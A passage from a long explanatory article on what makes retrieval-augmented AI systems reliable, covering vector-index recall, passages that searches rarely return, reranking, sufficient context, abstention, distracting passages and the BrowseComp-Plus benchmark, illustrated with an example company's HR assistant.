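This is less alarming than it sounds, since a query falls below 99% by missing just two of its 100 neighbours. With ten results per query, 5.8% to 7.3% of queries missed at least one neighbour. That is unsurprising, because an average of 99% allows one miss for every ten such queries.

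The results were much worse when the queries were unlike the stored data and the researchers had tuned the index without a log of real queries. When the search returned 100 results, 51% to 99.6% of queries fell below 99% recall. In the worst example, an IVF index that had supposedly reached 99% found only 37% of the ten nearest items on average. That search used text to find images, and employees' questions are probably closer to policy passages than captions are to pictures. But one of the three collections in this group was text with real user questions, and it had the same kind of problem.

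The example company could easily make this mistake, because it has no employee questions before launch and an engineer might tune the index by searching for some of the stored passages instead. Loh and Lee found that tuning on 1,000 real queries mostly solved the problem. Where the index could reach the 99% average, the share of queries below it dropped to between 4.5% and 18.7%.

Updating an index also reduces its accuracy over time. After five rounds of insertions and deletions, the share of queries with accuracy below 99% rose from 13.5% to 22.3% for an IVF index and from 11.1% to 16.7% for an HNSW index.

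Loh and Lee propose an index that guarantees a chosen recall for each query, with a small, chosen probability of failure. It took 2.5 times as long per query as a tuned HNSW index. They think most retrieval-augmented systems don't need that guarantee, because they usually tolerate a few missed neighbours. They recommend it for tasks where missing one item is an error, such as finding copied images or counting results. When they counted the most common tags among search results, approximate indexes gave a different top five from exact search for up to 27% of queries.

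### Passages that almost no question reaches

Some passages are hard to retrieve with any question. In 2008, Azzopardi and Vinay introduced a measure of this, called retrievability. For a document d and a large set of queries Q, it is

r(d) = (number of queries in Q that rank d in the top k) / |Q|

A document with a score of zero is in the collection, but none of those queries retrieve it. Researchers often compare whole systems using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if all documents are equally retrievable and 1 if only one document is ever retrieved.

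Embedding search appears to spread its results more evenly than keyword search. In *T-Retrievability*, Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025) ran 101,093 real search queries on 8.8 million passages, using a version of the measure that gives higher ranks more weight. The Gini coefficient was 0.47 for BM25 and 0.40 for an embedding-based retriever. These figures probably leave out passages that no query returned, because with every passage counted, even random results would give a coefficient of about 0.5. Chang and colleagues argue that some inequality is appropriate because some documents are relevant to more questions than others, so the figures don't mean that either retriever is unfair.

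In *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) counted how many passages ranked in the top three for at least one question. They used one of OpenAI's smaller embedding models on a set of hospital records and four sets of financial documents.

| Collection | Passages | Questions | Passages returned at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 2,160 | 1,709 | 25.4% |
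| ConvFinQA | 13,444 | 3,454 | 13.3% |
| FinQA | 16,940 | 6,251 | 16.9% |
| TAT-DQA | 16,552 | 9,059 | 24.0% |
| VQAonBD | 5,722 | 9,813 | 38.3% |

In the most striking result, three quarters of the hospital passages were never retrieved. The questions had 5,127 places for retrieved passages, more than twice the number of passages, and a language model had written the questions to reach passages that earlier ones had missed. All the patients had one of four abdominal conditions, so a question about one patient's scan probably matched many others' scans just as well. The company's 240 reports of leaking seals would pose the same difficulty.

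The financial results are harder to interpret because those questions weren't written to cover the whole collection. Kim and colleagues also note that some passages are boilerplate that nobody needs to retrieve.

Searches miss some passages partly because of the geometry of the embedding space. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) explains that as the number of dimensions grows, distances between vectors become more alike, and a few vectors, called hubs, appear among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Most vectors become "anti-hubs", which searches rarely or never return. Passages on popular topics can crowd out those on niche ones.

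*With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that embeddings alone can predict which items will be hard to retrieve, so a company could look for them before anyone uses the system. After launch, it could run a year of employee questions through the system and list the passages that were never retrieved. Making this list requires no answer key, but someone still has to decide which of those passages matter.

### Ranked eleventh

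If the leave rule ranks eleventh, the simplest fix is to pass more passages to the base model. In Dallaire's test, plain embedding search found 59.2% of the good passages with ten results and 79.8% with thirty. But thirty passages give the model three times as much to read, and *Re:CAP* points out that a longer list mostly adds passages from around the area the query already reaches. It won't include a relevant passage whose vector is far from the query's.

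The alternative is to improve the ranking. The table compares the main options, using the same embedding model throughout.

| Percentage of good passages found | Top 10 | Top 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 59.2 | 79.8 |
| Embedding and keyword search | 60.6 | 80.0 |
| Embedding search, then reranker | 83.5 | 81.9 |
| Both searches, then reranker | 88.2 | 93.0 |

Adding keyword search made little difference by itself, partly because of how systems merge its results with those from embedding search. In the usual method, which Dallaire used, a passage gets 1/(60 + its rank) from each list that includes it. If BM25 ranks the passage about error code TS-999 first and embedding search doesn't list it, the passage gets 1/61, or 0.0164. A passage that is eleventh in both lists gets 2/71, or 0.0282. Any passage in the top 61 of both lists scores higher than the one with the exact code. A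 reranker can correct this because keyword search has put the right passage among the candidates.

A reranker still depends on the first search. In Chang and colleagues' tests, an embedding model scored 37.1 on nDCG@10 when it reordered BM25's top 100 passages, and 42.1 when it searched the whole collection itself. BM25 had left some of the relevant passages out of its top 100.

Giving a reranker more candidates doesn't always help. In one of Dallaire's set-ups, increasing the candidates from 50 to 200 raised the best possible score for the top ten from 0.921 to 0.967, on a scale that gives the best passages the most weight, but the actual score stayed at 0.805. The longer list contained more good passages, but also more that only looked good.

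The gains in the table may be somewhat smaller elsewhere. They come from 50 questions, and a person checked the grading for only 20 of them. Dallaire also used embedding and keyword search to find the passages to grade, so a good passage that both missed wouldn't count against any of the methods. Still, the improvement from reranking is large, and reranking 50 candidates took only about a third of a second and cost $1.25 per thousand questions.

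### How much depends on the vector store

The vector store is the search component least likely to decide how reliable the answers are, at least for a collection the size of the example company's. In Dallaire's test, replacing exact search with full-precision HNSW made no difference at ten results. Using 8-bit vectors lowered the score by 7 percentage points, switching to a smaller embedding model from the same vendor lowered it by 9, and adding a reranker raised it by 24.

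A store can do more damage when it is badly set up. It can miss passages that the embedding model would have ranked first if it compresses vectors heavily without rescoring, is tuned on the wrong queries, or goes too long without maintenance after updates. These settings matter more in a collection of hundreds of millions of passages, where exact search may be too slow. Stale copies and wrong filters can remove the answer completely in a collection of any size, but they usually result from how a company maintains its documents and metadata, so buying a different store wouldn't fix them.

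The company can measure what share of the errors the index causes by running 300 real questions through both exact and approximate search and comparing the results. At the speed in Dallaire's test, the exact searches would take about 14 seconds. If both searches miss the leave rule, the index isn't the cause.

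## How the model uses the passages it receives

Suppose the search works and the half-day rule is the first of the ten passages in the prompt. Whether the model then answers correctly depends on the model, the instructions in the prompt and what the other passages contain. The same factors affect whether it will say so if the rule is missing.

### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines when a prompt contains enough to answer from, so that search errors can be separated from reading errors. A question and its retrieved text have sufficient context if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the text. The model may combine facts from several passages, but it may not assume connections that the text doesn't state.

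The passage "Staff may book annual leave in whole or half days" is sufficient context for the employee's question, but the newsletter item is not, because it announced only that rules on half days would follow. If one passage gives the length of a half day as three hours and another gives it as four, the context is sufficient only if it also shows which figure applies to her.

The definition of sufficient context doesn't require the text to be true, so an outdated policy can be sufficient for a wrong answer. Joren and colleagues chose this deliberately so that a system can judge sufficiency before replying, when there is no right answer to compare with.

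Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the judge, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. About 1,450 questions from three test sets were then sorted by whether their context was sufficient. On MuSiQue, whose questions each need two to four facts, 55.4% of questions had insufficient context.

Adding retrieved text made the models of the time more accurate overall but less likely to abstain (decline to answer). Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, since many of the passages did contain the answer. But when the context was insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained. Even with sufficient context, their errors were usually wrong answers rather than abstentions.

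More surprisingly, the stronger models were right on 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think this is mostly because the models already knew the answers from training. They also found right answers among questions that the models had failed without retrieval, and suggest several reasons:

- A yes-or-no question gives a guess a 50% chance.
- The passages may supply one missing fact while the model knows the other. In one example, they listed the actresses in a film, and the model had to know which of them had been in *Married... with Children*.
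- The model may guess the intended meaning of an ambiguous question.
- The judge may have mislabelled the context or the answer.

A system that refused to answer whenever the context was insufficient would lose all these right answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence estimate, and let the developer choose how cautious the system should be. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share of right answers by 2% to 10%. The example company would lose less from strict refusal on questions about its own policies.

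### When the right passage is in the prompt

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, March 2026) reported that small models mostly can't use a passage containing the answer. The main test covered four models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters. On questions each model had failed without retrieval, the largest got only 14.6% right when the prompt included such a passage, and the smallest got none right. Pandey required an exact match with the reference answer, but more lenient scoring would raise the largest model's result only to about 21%.

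The passages are a bigger problem. Pandey chose them by searching for each answer's words in a sample of about 2% of Wikipedia, and found a match for 756 of 1,000 questions. A sample that small is unlikely to explain the answers to three quarters of the questions, so many of the passages probably mentioned the right name or date in some other connection. If so, the context was insufficient, and a model was correct if it declined to answer.

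Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models passages that the test sets list as evidence. One of the models was Qwen2.5-7B, the largest in Pandey's main test. When the models answered, their answers exactly matched the reference 56.9% of the time. They could have answered some of these questions without the passages, but the result suggests that small models use good evidence much better than Pandey's results imply.

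Pandey's experiment is better evidence of distraction. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer's words, the 7-billion-parameter model got only 58.4% of the questions right that it had answered correctly without retrieval.

Larger and newer models do better but still make mistakes. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,452 questions about charts, tables and complicated page layouts. In one condition, the models received images of exactly the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence. The table gives accuracy for five of the models, with half credit for partly correct answers.

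| Model | Question only | With the right pages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.1 | 39.1 |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 13.2 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 81.7 |

Even the best of these models lost about 18 points with perfect retrieval. Some of the difficulty was in reading the images. Adding typed copies of the tables to the same pages raised accuracy on table questions by 13 to 14 points. A company whose pump specifications are in scanned tables might gain more from transcribing them than from a better search. Plain sentences such as the leave rule are much easier to read, but *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn from material in the prompt, found that leading models still ignore or misapply that material.

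Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, looked inside Llama 3 8B for the cause of wrong answers. They estimated how much each token's internal representation contributed to later ones, and drew the results as a network running from the question and passages to the answer. They compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers on each of three test sets. In the networks for right answers, information came from more places and passed through more intermediate steps than in the networks for wrong answers, where most of it passed through a few points.

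Guo and colleagues then mixed supporting and irrelevant passages. When the model answered wrongly, its early layers had combined the question's words with one another less, and had linked the question to possible answers in the passages sooner. The researchers interpret this as the model matching the question to possible answers by surface resemblance before working out the question's meaning.

Hard questions could produce both wrong answers and shallow networks, so the comparison alone doesn't establish a cause. A second experiment gives somewhat better evidence. In the early layers, the researchers increased attention within the question by 50% and halved attention to the passages. In later layers, they strengthened the question's influence on the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, about 34 more correct answers out of 667. The explanation probably accounts for some of this model's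 errors, but most of the errors remained.

### Getting a model to abstain

When the passages lack the answer, a model is much more likely to abstain if it has been instructed to. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) gave three older models 100 questions with no supporting text. By default, none abstained on any question. With an instruction to abstain, GPT-4o did so on all 100 and GPT-3.5-turbo on 62.

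Setiawan tested this with retrieved text in August 2026, using models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. For the missing-evidence condition, Setiawan replaced the supporting passages with five others that the retriever had ranked highly but that didn't contain the answer. The models answered at most 1% of the questions when told to abstain if the context was insufficient.

In another condition, one passage supported a wrong answer. For example, a passage that had named Tami Lynn as the singer of a song now named Anne Archer. The other four passages didn't mention either answer. With the same instruction, the models answered 41.6% of these questions on average, and 63% of their answers were the planted wrong one. Asking them to reason first about whether the passages were sufficient lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%.

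Setiawan counts every answer in this condition as a failure, which is strict, because the models were prompted to answer from the context and the altered passage was sufficient context under Joren and colleagues' definition. The models could answer only 12% of these questions from memory, so they usually had no way to notice the change. The experiment shows that telling a model to check for missing evidence doesn't protect it against false evidence. Luo, Rath and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 with convincing false documents and found that larger models are vulnerable too.

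One possible defence is to ask the model the same question without passages and abstain if the two answers differ. This cut the answer rate on misleading passages to 13.3%, but it also cut the answer rate when all the passages were good, from 79.3% to 33.4%. The check works only if the model can already answer the question without the passages, so it would not catch an outdated leave policy.

When the passages were good, even the simple instruction reduced the share of questions the model answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. A little over half of the lost answers had been wrong, and the rest had been right.

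Newer models can abstain less often than older ones. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the right answer from clinical multiple-choice questions and offered "insufficient information" as an option. GPT-4o chose it 38.2% of the time and GPT-5 19.2%. A list of plausible treatments may encourage guessing more than an open question does.

Abstention rates from different tests are hard to compare because researchers disagree about what a model should do when it knows the answer but the passages don't contain it. In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) say that the model should give the answer whatever the passages contain, and reply that there is no such information only when neither its own knowledge nor the passages include it. Setiawan counts an answer that isn't in the passages as an error. That standard is safer for questions about the company's leave rules, but it would be needlessly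 strict for a question about which day the Fourth of July falls on.

### Questions covered only in part

An employee might ask in one message whether she can take half days, carry unused leave over to next year, or sell it back. If the passages cover only half days, the model should answer that part and say it has no information on the others. Joren and colleagues would label these passages simply "insufficient", even though they answer one of her questions.

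*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a small pilot published in November, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small Llama 3.1 8B on five three-part questions about topics such as visas and university admission. Mohammadi wrote six sets of reference material for each question, covering one, two or all three parts. Each model answered each question five times with each set, and Mohammadi scored each part separately.

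| Percentage of parts | Haiku 4.5, no instruction | Haiku 4.5, told to use only the material | Llama 3.1 8B, no instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, told to use only the material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered, but answered anyway | 71 | 0 | 90 | 6 |
| Covered, with an unsupported claim added | 25 | 2 | 26 | 8 |
| Covered, but not answered | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

The two-sentence instruction was to answer only from the material and to point out any part of the question the material didn't cover. A prompt with only "if they do not contain the answer, say so" is less clear about what to do when the passages answer part of a question, so the company could improve its prompt by telling the model to point out the parts they don't cover.

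The remaining errors were mostly overstatements. For instance, according to the material, most programmes require an English score of 6.5, but the model wrote that the required score was 6.5. Such errors are hard for a user to notice because the rest of the answer is correct and well sourced.

Added claims are also hard to count. The table uses Haiku as the judge. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers, the rate of added claims under the instruction rose from 2% to 17% for Haiku's answers and from 8% to 19% for Llama's. The evaluation tool RAGAS did badly at this task because it counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. Mohammadi labelled samples by hand and often disagreed with both judges about what counted as overstatement. There were only 30 cases, all by one author, so the exact rates matter less than the large effect of the instruction.

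### Near misses

The warehouse rule on half days is a near miss for an office worker's question, meaning a passage that is true and closely related but applies to someone else. Retrievers are especially likely to return near misses because these passages resemble the question almost as much as the right one does.

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, October 2026) compared near misses with false statements on 959 multiple-choice questions. For example, a question might ask for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015. The near miss correctly gives the figure for 2016, while the false passage gives the 2016 figure as the one for 2015, so both lead to the same wrong answer. The researchers tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and counted only questions that each model had answered correctly without being given a passage.

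| Passages in the prompt | Wrong answer chosen after a near miss | Wrong answer chosen after a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Correct passage first, then misleading | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Misleading passage first, then correct | 1.4% | 38.1% |

Near-miss passages did little harm when the correct passage was also present. Without it, they misled the models in more than a quarter of cases, although much of this came from one older model, OLMo-2-13B, and the other five averaged 20.6%. These models had known the right answer to every question counted and could have ignored the passage, so the danger may be greater for a company's private facts, which a model is unlikely to know.

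The models often failed to recognise that a near-miss passage didn't apply to the question. When asked directly, they recognised 62.4% of near misses. Even when a model recognised one, it chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time when answering the question separately. An instruction to use only applicable passages halved the error rate to 15.1% when the only passage was a near miss, and raised abstention from 12.2% to 77.9%. It also lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when the only passage was the correct one.

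These models were small, and Wang and colleagues turned off the step-by-step reasoning mode in those that had one. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent commercial models on 270 questions about long documents. It added four documents, either on the same topic as the right one or chosen without regard to topic, with similar lengths in both cases.

| Percentage correct | Right document alone | With four related documents | With four random documents |
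|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

Related documents were more distracting than random ones for two of the models, but only by a few points, and for Gemini the random ones were more distracting. The results for GPT-5 mini were statistically significant only when the researchers combined the tests with two and four added documents. So distraction still affects current models, but the effect is fairly small when the right document is present.

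Similar but irrelevant passages can do more damage when a system searches repeatedly, because they can shape the next query. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) describes chemistry searches that settled on a similar but irrelevant family of compounds. Accuracy was 30.9% in those runs and 84.8% in the others. Harder questions probably explain some of the gap, since they also make this mistake more likely.

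### The order of the passages

The best-known claim about how models use long prompts is that they overlook what is in the middle. *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026) summarises the experiments behind this claim, which Liu and colleagues ran on models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3. The models did best when the relevant document was at the beginning or end of the prompt. GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when that document was in the middle.

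The effect is now much smaller. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in October 2026 with 20 documents per question, moving the right one between five positions. In English, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions per language, two points is ten questions, so some of the gap may be chance. The gap was larger in some other languages, for example 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. When the DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering, their accuracy varied less with position.

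But the other 19 documents were random, so the right one was easy to recognise. Position seems to matter more when passages give conflicting answers. In Wang and colleagues' test, putting the false passage first made the models nearly ten times as likely to choose its answer. Their prompt placed the question before the passages, so the effect could come from the passage being first or from its being nearest to the question.

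Some models that read images still favour early documents. In *BERAG* (2026), Qwen3-VL did best when the right document was among the first four of 20. *Lost at the End* (2026) found a preference for early passages in most of the model and test combinations it examined.

Position may matter less in practice than in these tests. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that the effect is marginal in real retrieval systems, where distracting passages occupy the favoured positions too. The company has little reason to worry about a leave rule in fifth place if the other nine passages are about something else. It has more reason to worry about the order if an old version of the policy ranks just above the new one, especially with a small model.

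### Not retrieved or not there

A model that abstains whenever its passages lack the answer still can't tell why they lack it. Suppose two employees ask about benefits, and the system builds these prompts (the passages are invented):

> Answer the query using only the sources below. If they do not contain the answer, say so.
>
> (benefits-faq.docx) The company pays for one eye test a year …
>
> (travel-policy.pdf) Staff may use hotel gyms during business trips …
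>
> … and eight more passages, none about gym fees
>
> Query: Does the company help pay for gym membership?

> Answer the query using only the sources below. If they do not contain the answer, say so.
>
> (benefits-faq.docx) The company pays for one eye test a year …
>
> (leave-policy.pdf) Parents may take unpaid leave if childcare falls through …
>
> … and eight more passages, none about childcare costs
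>
> Query: Does the company help pay for childcare?

The knowledge base contains nothing about gym fees, so the most useful reply to the first employee is that the company's documents mention no such benefit. For the second query, a passage ranked fourteenth says that employees with children under five receive $150 a month towards nursery fees, so the most useful reply is "Yes, $150 a month if your child is under five."

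Both prompts contain related passages but no answer, so the model can report only that the passages it received don't answer the question. Answering "The company doesn't offer this" would cost the second employee $150 a month.

A sufficiency check can't distinguish the two cases either, because it would label both prompts insufficient. In Setiawan's missing-evidence test, the experimenter had left the supporting passages out. Abstaining was the right response to the prompt, but a user who took it to mean that no evidence existed would have been wrong.

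How likely it is that an unseen answer exists depends on two numbers that the prompt doesn't contain. Let c be the share of questions whose answer is somewhere in the knowledge base, and r the share of those for which the retriever returns it. When the passages don't contain the answer, the probability that the knowledge base does is

c(1 − r) / [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)]

If the documents answer half of all questions and the retriever finds 80% of those answers, the documents contain the answer in 17% of the cases where the model replies "not found". If the documents answer 90% of questions, the same retriever raises that share to 64%, so "not found" would usually mean the search had failed. Improving the retriever until it finds 98% of the answers would lower the share to 15%.

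In Pandey's experiment, the top five passages from embedding search lacked the answer's words for 837 of the 1,000 questions. For 593 of those 837 (71%), the words appeared elsewhere in the corpus. Many of these matches were probably coincidental, so the true share of missed answers was lower.

The company could estimate both numbers by having someone look up the answers to a few hundred real questions by hand. The system could also search again before replying. A query for "nursery fees" would probably find the childcare passage, while further searches about gyms would keep finding nothing. Each failed search makes it more likely that the answer isn't in the knowledge base, but by less than the retriever's average success rate suggests, because similar queries often miss the same passages.

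## The argument that retrieval decides reliability

ByteByteGo's claim that no model can answer correctly once the embedding model fails is too strong, but a more careful version of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The facts needed for the answers are not in the base model's weights.
2. The base model can use only the passages that the retriever returns.
3. Given the right passages, most capable models answer correctly.
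4. So when one system is more reliable than another, the main reason is usually better retrieval.

The argument is most convincing for a system like the example company's, which searches once, uses the employee's own words as the query, and answers from private documents. A better model can't make up for a missing passage about the leave policy, and any leading model can read the rule once it is retrieved. But the company's choice of search components can make a very large difference, as it did in Dallaire's test.

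The conclusion needs a fourth premise, that retrieval quality varies more between systems than reading quality does. If every company had an excellent retriever, the other three premises could be true and the remaining differences in reliability would still come from the models.

### Testing the premises

Whether the facts are in the weights depends on the questions. In September 2026, Anand, Santra and colleagues gave closed-book tests to three open-weight models with 8 to 26 billion parameters (*One Size Does Not Fit All!*). The models' answers exactly matched the reference 42.5% to 55.8% of the time on TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions, but only 4.9% to 9.4% of the time on MuSiQue's multi-fact questions. The first premise is therefore about half wrong for trivia and nearly right for obscure chains of facts.

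The second premise is true of any fact that the model doesn't already know. But the retriever's results depend on the query, which the base model writes or rewrites in many systems, so good retrieval can depend on the base model as well as the search components.

The third premise holds best for short facts in plain prose. It holds less well for the charts and tables that Sourati and colleagues tested, and for programming. Ke, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All RAGs Are Created Equal*, tested a system on a set of programming problems called APPS, with harder problems given more weight in the score. The system scored 15.2 out of 100 without retrieval and 56.0 with what the researchers considered ideal context. On a bug-fixing task, however, it scored higher with the passages that BM25 found than with the supposedly ideal context, 76.5 against 70.0, so an oracle test doesn't always give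 the highest score a system could reach.

### An accounting formula

Some simple arithmetic makes the argument easier to test. Let

- r be the share of questions for which the prompt contains sufficient context
- u be the share of those questions that the model answers correctly
- b be the share of the other questions that it answers correctly anyway, from its weights or by guessing

Out of 100 questions, 100r come with sufficient context, and the model gets a fraction u of them right. It gets a fraction b of the other 100(1 − r) right. So

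accuracy = r·u + (1 − r)·b

If a better search supplies the missing text for one more question, the chance of answering it correctly rises from b to u, so each extra point of r adds u − b points of accuracy. Each extra point of u adds only r points, because better reading helps only when the prompt contains the answer.

Suppose the example company runs two assistants. The HR assistant has a poor retriever, but its documents are easy to read. The pump assistant nearly always finds the right page, but many of the specifications are in scanned tables that its model often misreads.

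| | HR assistant | Pump assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient context arrives (r) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Right with sufficient context (u) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Right without it (b) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy | 60.0% | 57.8% |
| Accuracy if search were perfect | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy if reading were perfect | 66.0% | 95.8% |

The two assistants are almost equally accurate, so the company couldn't tell from their overall scores what to fix. For the HR assistant, each additional point of r adds 0.75 points of accuracy and each additional point of u adds 0.60. For the pump assistant, the figures are 0.45 and 0.95. The room for improvement matters even more. The HR assistant's r could rise by 40 points but its u by only 10, so a perfect search would add 30 points of accuracy and a perfect reader would add six.

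ByteByteGo's claim amounts to setting b to zero. Accuracy is then r·u, which can't exceed r, so the HR assistant could never get more than 60% right with any model. When b is above zero, accuracy can exceed r, because a perfect reader would score r + (1 − r)·b, which is 66% for the HR assistant. On trivia questions with a b of 0.4 to 0.5, the same r would allow 76% to 80%.

A closed-book score gives only a rough estimate of b. Failed searches may involve more obscure subjects than average, and irrelevant passages can cause a model to miss questions it would have answered correctly without them.

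The argument's conclusion holds for some values and fails for others. Suppose b is zero and the company is choosing between two models with u of 0.88 and 0.92, and between two retrievers with r of 0.60 and 0.90. The better model adds 2 to 4 points of accuracy, and the better retriever adds 26 to 28. If u were instead 0.55 and 0.92 for the models, and r were 0.85 and 0.90 for the retrievers, the better model would add 31 to 33 points and the better retriever 3 to 5.

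In practice, changing one of these quantities often changes another. Giving the model more passages raises r but also adds irrelevant text, which can lower u. If the HR assistant raised r from 0.60 to 0.70 this way, its accuracy would improve only if u stayed above about 0.79. A model that writes its own queries also affects r.

### BrowseComp-Plus

To separate search from reading, researchers need a fixed collection of documents and a record of which ones contain the evidence. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, August 2025) provides both. It builds on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 web-research questions written to be very hard to answer but easy to check. OpenAI's o3, which was given the answers, searched the web for pages that supported them. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking whether the pages were enough to answer each question and adding others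 where they weren't.

This left 830 questions and a collection of 100,195 documents. Most of the documents are distractors, which the researchers found by splitting each question into simpler ones and searching Google for each one.

The models worked as search agents. Each search returned five documents, each cut off after its first 512 tokens. In the oracle test, the models received all the evidence documents for the question instead of searching. The table gives the percentage of right answers for three of the models.

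| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Oracle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58 | 35.42 | 93.49 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.49 | 10.36 | 83.25 |
| GPT-5 | 55.90 | 70.12 | not run |

The results in the table support the argument. Both models in the oracle test improved greatly. With the evidence supplied, Qwen3-32B, the weakest model in the table, scored 13 points higher than GPT-5 did with the better retriever. The facts were also mostly absent from the weights. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) found in *CORE* that an agent not allowed to search answered only 4.58% of the same questions correctly.

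The scores support the opposite view, that the choice of model matters more than the choice of retriever. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the retriever, replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 adds 35 points, and replacing Qwen3-32B with GPT-5 adds 60. Replacing BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B adds at most 22 points for any of the ten models in the main comparison, the largest gain being Claude Sonnet 4's. GPT-5 with BM25 also scores 20 points higher than GPT-4.1 with the better retriever.

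Such comparisons depend heavily on which models and retrievers the researchers include. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested three newer open-weight models (GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) on the same questions, with five retrievers each. Each model scored 17 or 18 points higher with its best retriever than with its worst. When the models used the same retriever, the best scored only 4 to 7 points higher than the worst, so the retriever seems to matter much more than the model.

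But Lu and colleagues also tested a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with two of the retrievers. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B it scored 64.7%, while the other three models scored 33% to 39%. Including it widens the gap between models to 32 points, which makes the choice of model seem more important again. A company choosing among several leading models is probably closer to the comparison without DeepSeek-V4-Pro, since leading models tend to be similar in ability.

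### What the oracle test changes

The 58-point difference between GPT-4.1's oracle score and its score with the better retriever reflects more than the retriever's mistakes, because the oracle test also removes the distracting documents and the need to plan a search.

Accuracy can also depend on how much of each document the model sees. The average document has more than 5,000 words, but the agents normally saw only the first 512 tokens. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer didn't appear in that opening part of any document that contained it. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6% with the same retriever. Qwen3-32B gained only 1.3 points because it opened a document for only about one question in four.

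The way the annotators selected questions also favours the third premise. They kept a question only if they judged that the documents were enough to answer it. A company's real questions are messier, and some of its policies are ambiguous even to the people who wrote them.

Still, models other than GPT-4.1 also had high oracle scores. The three smaller models that Lu and colleagues tested scored between 90.4% and 94.7% when they received the evidence directly.

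Those oracle scores fell to between 77.6% and 89.2% when the researchers used GPT-5.4 to translate the documents, so that each question's evidence was in one of twelve languages, including English. The questions stayed in English. GPT-OSS-20B lost the most, almost 13 points. When Qwen3-Embedding-8B did the search, the three models' accuracy fell from 33–39% to 12–18%. A company with offices in several countries could therefore have trouble with both stages, though search got worse by more.

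### How much of the model's advantage comes from searching

Much of GPT-5's lead on BrowseComp-Plus came from finding more evidence. The table compares the three models when they used Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

| Model | Searches per question | Evidence documents found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.9 | 7.8% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.7 | 36.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5 | 21.7 | 79.0% | 70.1% |

All three models used the same retriever, so they found different evidence because of how often they searched and what they searched for. They differed less in how well they read. GPT-4.1 led Qwen3-32B by 25 points when both had to search with the embedding model, but by only 10 in the oracle test. Even that 10-point gap is partly due to prompt length, because the evidence for 50 of the questions Qwen3-32B got wrong was too long for its prompt.

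A strong model can also make up for a weak retriever. When Chen and colleagues used each full question as a single BM25 query, the top 100 results contained only 4.7% of the evidence documents. GPT-5 found 61.7% of the evidence documents with the same BM25 search because it wrote better queries. It ran about 23 searches per question with five results each, so it saw at most about 115 documents, not many more than the 100 from the single query.

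The same model can search well or badly depending on how much it reasons. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning setting from low to high increased its searches per question from 1.9 to 23.9, the share of evidence it found from 17% to 49%, and its accuracy from 13.4% to 34.6%. At the high setting, replacing BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B raised accuracy by 13.5 points, less than the 21 points gained from the extra reasoning.

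Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, estimated how much of the difference between agents comes from finding evidence. They ran six agents on the BrowseComp-Plus questions with the same retriever, and accuracy ranged from 38.0% to 74.1%. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a document containing the answer and others did not. Agents that retrieved such a document were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others.

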